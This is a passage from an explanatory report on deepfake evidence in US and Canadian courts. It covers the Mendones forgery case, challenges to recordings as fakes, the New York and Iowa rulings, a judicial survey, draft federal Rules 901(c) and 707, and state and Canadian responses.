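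The brother may honestly misidentify the voice, since listeners in Barrington and colleagues' experiment usually mistook a clone for the real speaker. Courts already accept this kind of testimony. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the body of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, describes *Burnley v. Valentin*, a Virginia case about a phone recording that the defendant called a deepfake. After a hearing, the judge found the recording authenticated because someone who knew the defendant's voice had identified it.

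Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, told NBC News that his wife could cheaply clone his voice, take a threatening message to any courthouse and get a restraining order "every single time". Judges often grant emergency orders before hearing from the accused, so there may be nobody present to say the voice is fake.

### Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield

The best-documented AI forgery in a US court comes from a California housing dispute. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports that Ariel and Maridol Mendones represented themselves. They asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski to rule for them without a trial, and their exhibits included two videos in which a witness named Geri Haas seemed to testify.

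They had also submitted an apparently genuine video of Haas, so the judge could compare it with the suspect clips. In those clips, the woman spoke in a monotone and her mouth did not match the words. EDRM reports that the picture also looped. At a hearing in June 2025, Maridol Mendones said that some witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or could not be contacted. One file's metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus as the camera. Mendones's account depended on Apple's AI features, but eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake videos and images lead to terminating sanctions* (2025) quotes the judge's objection that those features need at least an iPhone 15 Pro.

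Kolakowski dismissed the whole case in September 2025. She refused to reconsider in early November, according to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*.

Daniel Capra, the law professor who prepares the federal committee's papers, calls this one of the worst deepfakes ever. Another exhibit showed a man in colour pasted into a black-and-white picture from a doorbell camera. Kolakowski remained suspicious of other exhibits, but wrote that she lacked the time, money and technical expertise to examine them. The case is good evidence that judges can catch crude forgeries, but it also suggests that they might miss better ones.

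### Parties who call a recording fake

Accusations of forgery are more common in the published cases than proven forgeries. Capra's April 2026 paper lists seven recent cases, and *Mendones* is the only one in which a court found that AI had made an exhibit. The table shows the other six:

| Case | Who alleged a fake | Basis for the claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Matter of M.S.* (New York) | Mother in a child abuse case | A man who had held the videos had technical skills | Videos ruled inadmissible |
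| *State v. Amyda* (Iowa) | Defendant in a sexual abuse trial | Deepfakes exist | Video admitted |
| *DeMissie v. Ford* (Nevada) | Man suing a casino | A 2.44-second jolt in the footage | Claim rejected |
| *United States v. Martinez* (California) | Criminal defendant | Hoped to find proof by inspecting wiretap equipment | Inspection refused |
| *Burnley v. Valentin* (Virginia) | Defendant in a contract dispute | Denied that the voice was theirs | Recording authenticated |
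| *Bryan v. City of Philadelphia* (Pennsylvania) | Man who said he was wrongly convicted | Alleged that police footage was altered | Failed on procedural grounds |

Lawyers were challenging recordings as possible deepfakes before convincing fakes became easy to make. Guy Reffitt was the first person tried over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and his lawyer suggested that some of the recordings against him might be deepfakes. The jury convicted him on every count in March 2022. In 2023 the family of Walter Huang, who died when his Tesla crashed on Autopilot, wanted to question Elon Musk about remarks he made on the system's safety in a 2016 interview. Tesla's lawyers said they could not vouch for the recording because Musk is often the subject of deepfakes. The judge called that argument deeply troubling.

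Even a defence that fails can take time and money to rebut. In *DeMissie*, the judge watched the footage privately, the police supplied a sworn statement and the casino paid for a forensic report to answer a claim based on one jolt in a video. Judges have some ways to limit such defences. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a decision barring a defendant from demonstrating to the jury how easily anyone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in that case. Such limits matter most in criminal trials, where a defendant needs only to create a reasonable doubt.

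### New York and Iowa disagree about matching details

New York's highest court ruled for the mother in *Matter of M.S.* in February 2026, by four votes to three. According to Pryor Cashman's *New York Court of Appeals gives lawyers powerful arguments to challenge admission*, the videos came from a hacked security camera and seemed to show an adult sexually abusing a child. A police investigator testified that the room and some objects in the videos matched those in the house.

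In *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)*, Wilson (2026) held for the majority that this was not enough. Forgers often start from real footage of real places, so a familiar sofa does not show that the event took place. The dissenters feared that anyone could now say "deepfake" without evidence and force the other side to hire an expert. amNewYork's *Child abuse ruling splits state high court* reports that one dissenter, Madeline Singas, also raised the limits of AI technology at the time of the incident. The ruling is narrower than the dissents suggest, because the majority said that other witnesses could have authenticated the videos (quoted in New York Appellate Digest, 2026).

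On 9 October 2026, Iowa's Supreme Court accepted matching details as evidence that a video was authentic. Brown (2026) explains in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that a woman had received a video of someone abusing her in her sleep. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that made the recording, but the court upheld the conviction because the defence had offered only speculation about deepfakes.

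The Iowa evidence was stronger, since a forger would have needed to know what the victim wore and what her room and the tattoo looked like. But someone with private photographs of the couple might know all of that, and New York's reasoning will become more persuasive as generators improve. A better safeguard is to examine the phone or camera itself. The forensic examiner Lars Daniel, whose article Capra reproduces, checks whether the file sits among thousands of others with consistent dates and whether a screenshot of a message has a matching entry in the phone's message database. The device is sometimes unavailable, as it was in *Amyda*.

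### How many judges have met the problem

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, asked federal trial and bankruptcy judges whether any party had challenged an item as a deepfake. Of the 929 who answered, 15 said yes. Ten had seen one such challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28.

The real number of forgeries could be higher or lower than the survey suggests. Some challenges may be unfounded, and one judge's example turned out to concern a zoomed-in clip, but unnoticed forgeries go uncounted. More than half of the judges did not reply, and the survey did not cover state courts, which handle most family disputes and restraining orders. Erica Yew, a California judge, believes AI-made or altered evidence is much more common than public reports suggest, and knows of no central register where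 courts can record it.

A forgery can do harm even if no court rules on it. One judge reported a case in which an informant gave prosecutors false audiovisual evidence and a grand jury indicted an innocent person. The prosecutors later dropped the charges without explanation. The details came out only in January 2026, when another court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. It is unclear from the survey report whether the false evidence was made with AI.

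### Draft Rule 901(c)

The committee has drafted an addition to Rule 901 but has not proposed it for adoption. Under the draft, a party who calls an item a deepfake must first offer evidence from which a reasonable person could find that generative AI fabricated it. If the challenger does so, the party offering the item must convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

In the voicemail example, Ben's denial alone would change nothing. If he produced phone company records showing no call to Ann that day, Ann would have to persuade the judge that the voicemail was authentic. According to the committee's explanatory note, a witness who recognises the voice will not ordinarily be enough. She might hand over her phone for examination. If the judge still put the chance of authenticity at 30%, he or she would exclude the voicemail. At 60%, the jury would hear it and could still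 reject it, so the draft moves only part of the decision from the jury to the judge.

Some alternatives use a different trigger:

| Approach | What the challenger must do | What the other side must then show |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 901 today | Nothing special | A reasonable jury could find the item genuine |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | Offer evidence that could support a finding of AI fabrication | More likely than not genuine, in the judge's view |
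| Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's proposal | Give a specific reason to suspect AI | More likely than not genuine, in the judge's view |
| New York's ruling, as the dissenters read it | Say "deepfake" | Enough to rebut the claim, perhaps from an expert |

The first step of Rule 901(c) mostly codifies what the Iowa court did without it. The second step is a real change, but its value depends on who can use it, because a poor defendant may be unable to pay for the analysis that would expose a good forgery.

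If judges accepted a detector's score as sufficient evidence, a rich litigant with a weak case might pay to test a genuine clip with several detectors and report only a "fake" result. If each of five detectors wrongly flagged 10% of genuine clips and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one "fake" result would be 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Real detectors often share mistakes, so the true chance would be lower, but judges would still need to ask how many tools the challenger had tried.

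The draft also does not help someone who is absent when the recording is played, as in Schlegel's restraining-order example. In that situation, the judge has to ask questions without being prompted. A checklist that the National Center for State Courts helped to publish suggests asking where an item came from, who had access to it, whether anyone has altered it and what else supports it.

### Proposed Rule 707 deals with a different problem

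News reports often mention Rule 901(c) together with proposed Rule 707, which covers output that everyone knows came from AI. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by someone who only ran the software. Human experts have to show that their methods are reliable, but a party might avoid that requirement by offering the machine's output without an expert. Rule 707 would apply the same standards to that output. It would do little against a forged voicemail, which a party presents as a recording of a real event, but it could cover a deepfake detector's result for that voicemail if a party offered it without an expert.

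The committee published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025 and received more than 70 written responses. Many respondents said the term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee revised the text but decided not to republish it yet.

At a sentencing hearing in Arizona, a dead man's family showed an AI recreation of him forgiving his killer in words his sister had imagined. Everyone knew the video was synthetic, but the judge treated the forgiveness as coming from the victim's heart and imposed 10.5 years for manslaughter. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) reports that an appeals court vacated the sentence on 30 September 2026 because disclosing that the video was synthetic did not cure the problem of attributing invented words to the victim.

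### Are judges better than jurors at spotting fakes?

Capra argues that judges will become better than jurors at recognising deepfakes because they see more of them, but the best available test gives this little support so far. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts as authentic or AI-generated. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance, and legal training made no difference.

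People accepted synthetic images and audio too easily, and too often dismissed genuine video and text as fake. Either mistake could change a verdict. Their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, and they were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately.

The below-chance result probably reflects the 28 items as well as the people judging them. With so few items, a handful of odd-looking genuine clips can lower the average, and earlier studies found average accuracy slightly above 50%. The participants also lacked the help a trial provides, such as witnesses, cross-examination and the history of the file. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on judges to detect forgeries by looking or listening, but weaker evidence against having them decide whether evidence is authentic. A judge can order an examination of a phone before trial, whereas jurors have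 to work with what the parties show them.

It was not a mock trial, either. A realistic experiment would give mock jurors a whole case, vary whether the recording was genuine and whether the defence called it fake, and let them deliberate before reaching a verdict. It would also need a version without the recording, to show how much the recording affected the verdict. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, which come close to one part of this, many viewers still relied on a confession after being warned that it was fake. If jurors behave the same way, telling them to disregard a forgery they have already watched will not fully remove its influence. That is a good reason to decide whether a recording is genuine before the jury sees it.

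### Whether to change the rules now

The committee is waiting mainly because courts have reported so few cases. Existing law also worked in *Amyda*, and the dismissal in *Mendones* may deter others. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School argues that the current rules already let courts deter and detect forgeries, including AI ones. The gap he sees, which Rule 707 was meant to fill, is in cases such as a police officer testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

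Another law professor, Ed Cheng, expects that if fakes become common, jurors will adjust by asking who is presenting a video instead of trusting it for its own sake. He points out that courts have no special rules for eyewitnesses, although jurors overrate them too. Capra replies that forgeries would fool many jurors before they adjusted. The adjustment also creates a problem, because jurors who discount all video will discount genuine video of an assault.

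Those who want to act now argue that rulemaking is slow. Even if the committee had sent Rule 901(c) out for comment in May 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028, and the earliest possible date is now later. Judges are split on whether to amend the rules. In the survey, 55% of those who had never encountered a deepfake challenge wanted an amendment, compared with five of the 15 who had, though 15 judges are too few to show that experience changes their views.

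The committee planned a symposium in October 2026 to ask technical experts whether either rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. That month, OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could cause difficulties for US courts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Neither rule has been adopted, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

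The committee's caution about the first step seems reasonable, since most judges already say they would require some initial showing. The case for the second step is stronger, because it would add no burden in trials where nobody has evidence of forgery, and under today's standard judges can admit a doubtful recording even when someone has such evidence.

### Louisiana, California and Canada

States can move faster than the federal committee. Since August 2025, Louisiana has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before they offer it. A lawyer who fails to disclose that an exhibit was artificially manipulated, and should have known it was, can be punished. The rule puts the duty on someone who can question the client and inspect the original file. It would not have covered the Mendones plaintiffs, who had no lawyer.

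A 2025 California bill, SB 11, proposed that the Judicial Council, which writes the state's court rules, study how AI affects evidence and draft rules where necessary. The federal committee's papers list California, New York and Texas as states where policymakers were addressing deepfake evidence.

Canada has issued guidance to judges instead of adopting a new rule. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes how the guidance applies existing principles to two risks, fake evidence presented as genuine and genuine evidence dismissed as fake. Under the guidance, judges should neither accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists nor brush it aside, and should base their decision on the rest of the evidence. The guidance cites *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario case in which the court rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated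 police body-camera footage.

*Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules* reports that Canadian litigators expect more of both problems (Mach, 2026). The council can update its advice much faster than US rule-makers can amend Rule 901. But the guidance is not binding, so two Canadian judges could still demand quite different proof for the same voicemail.
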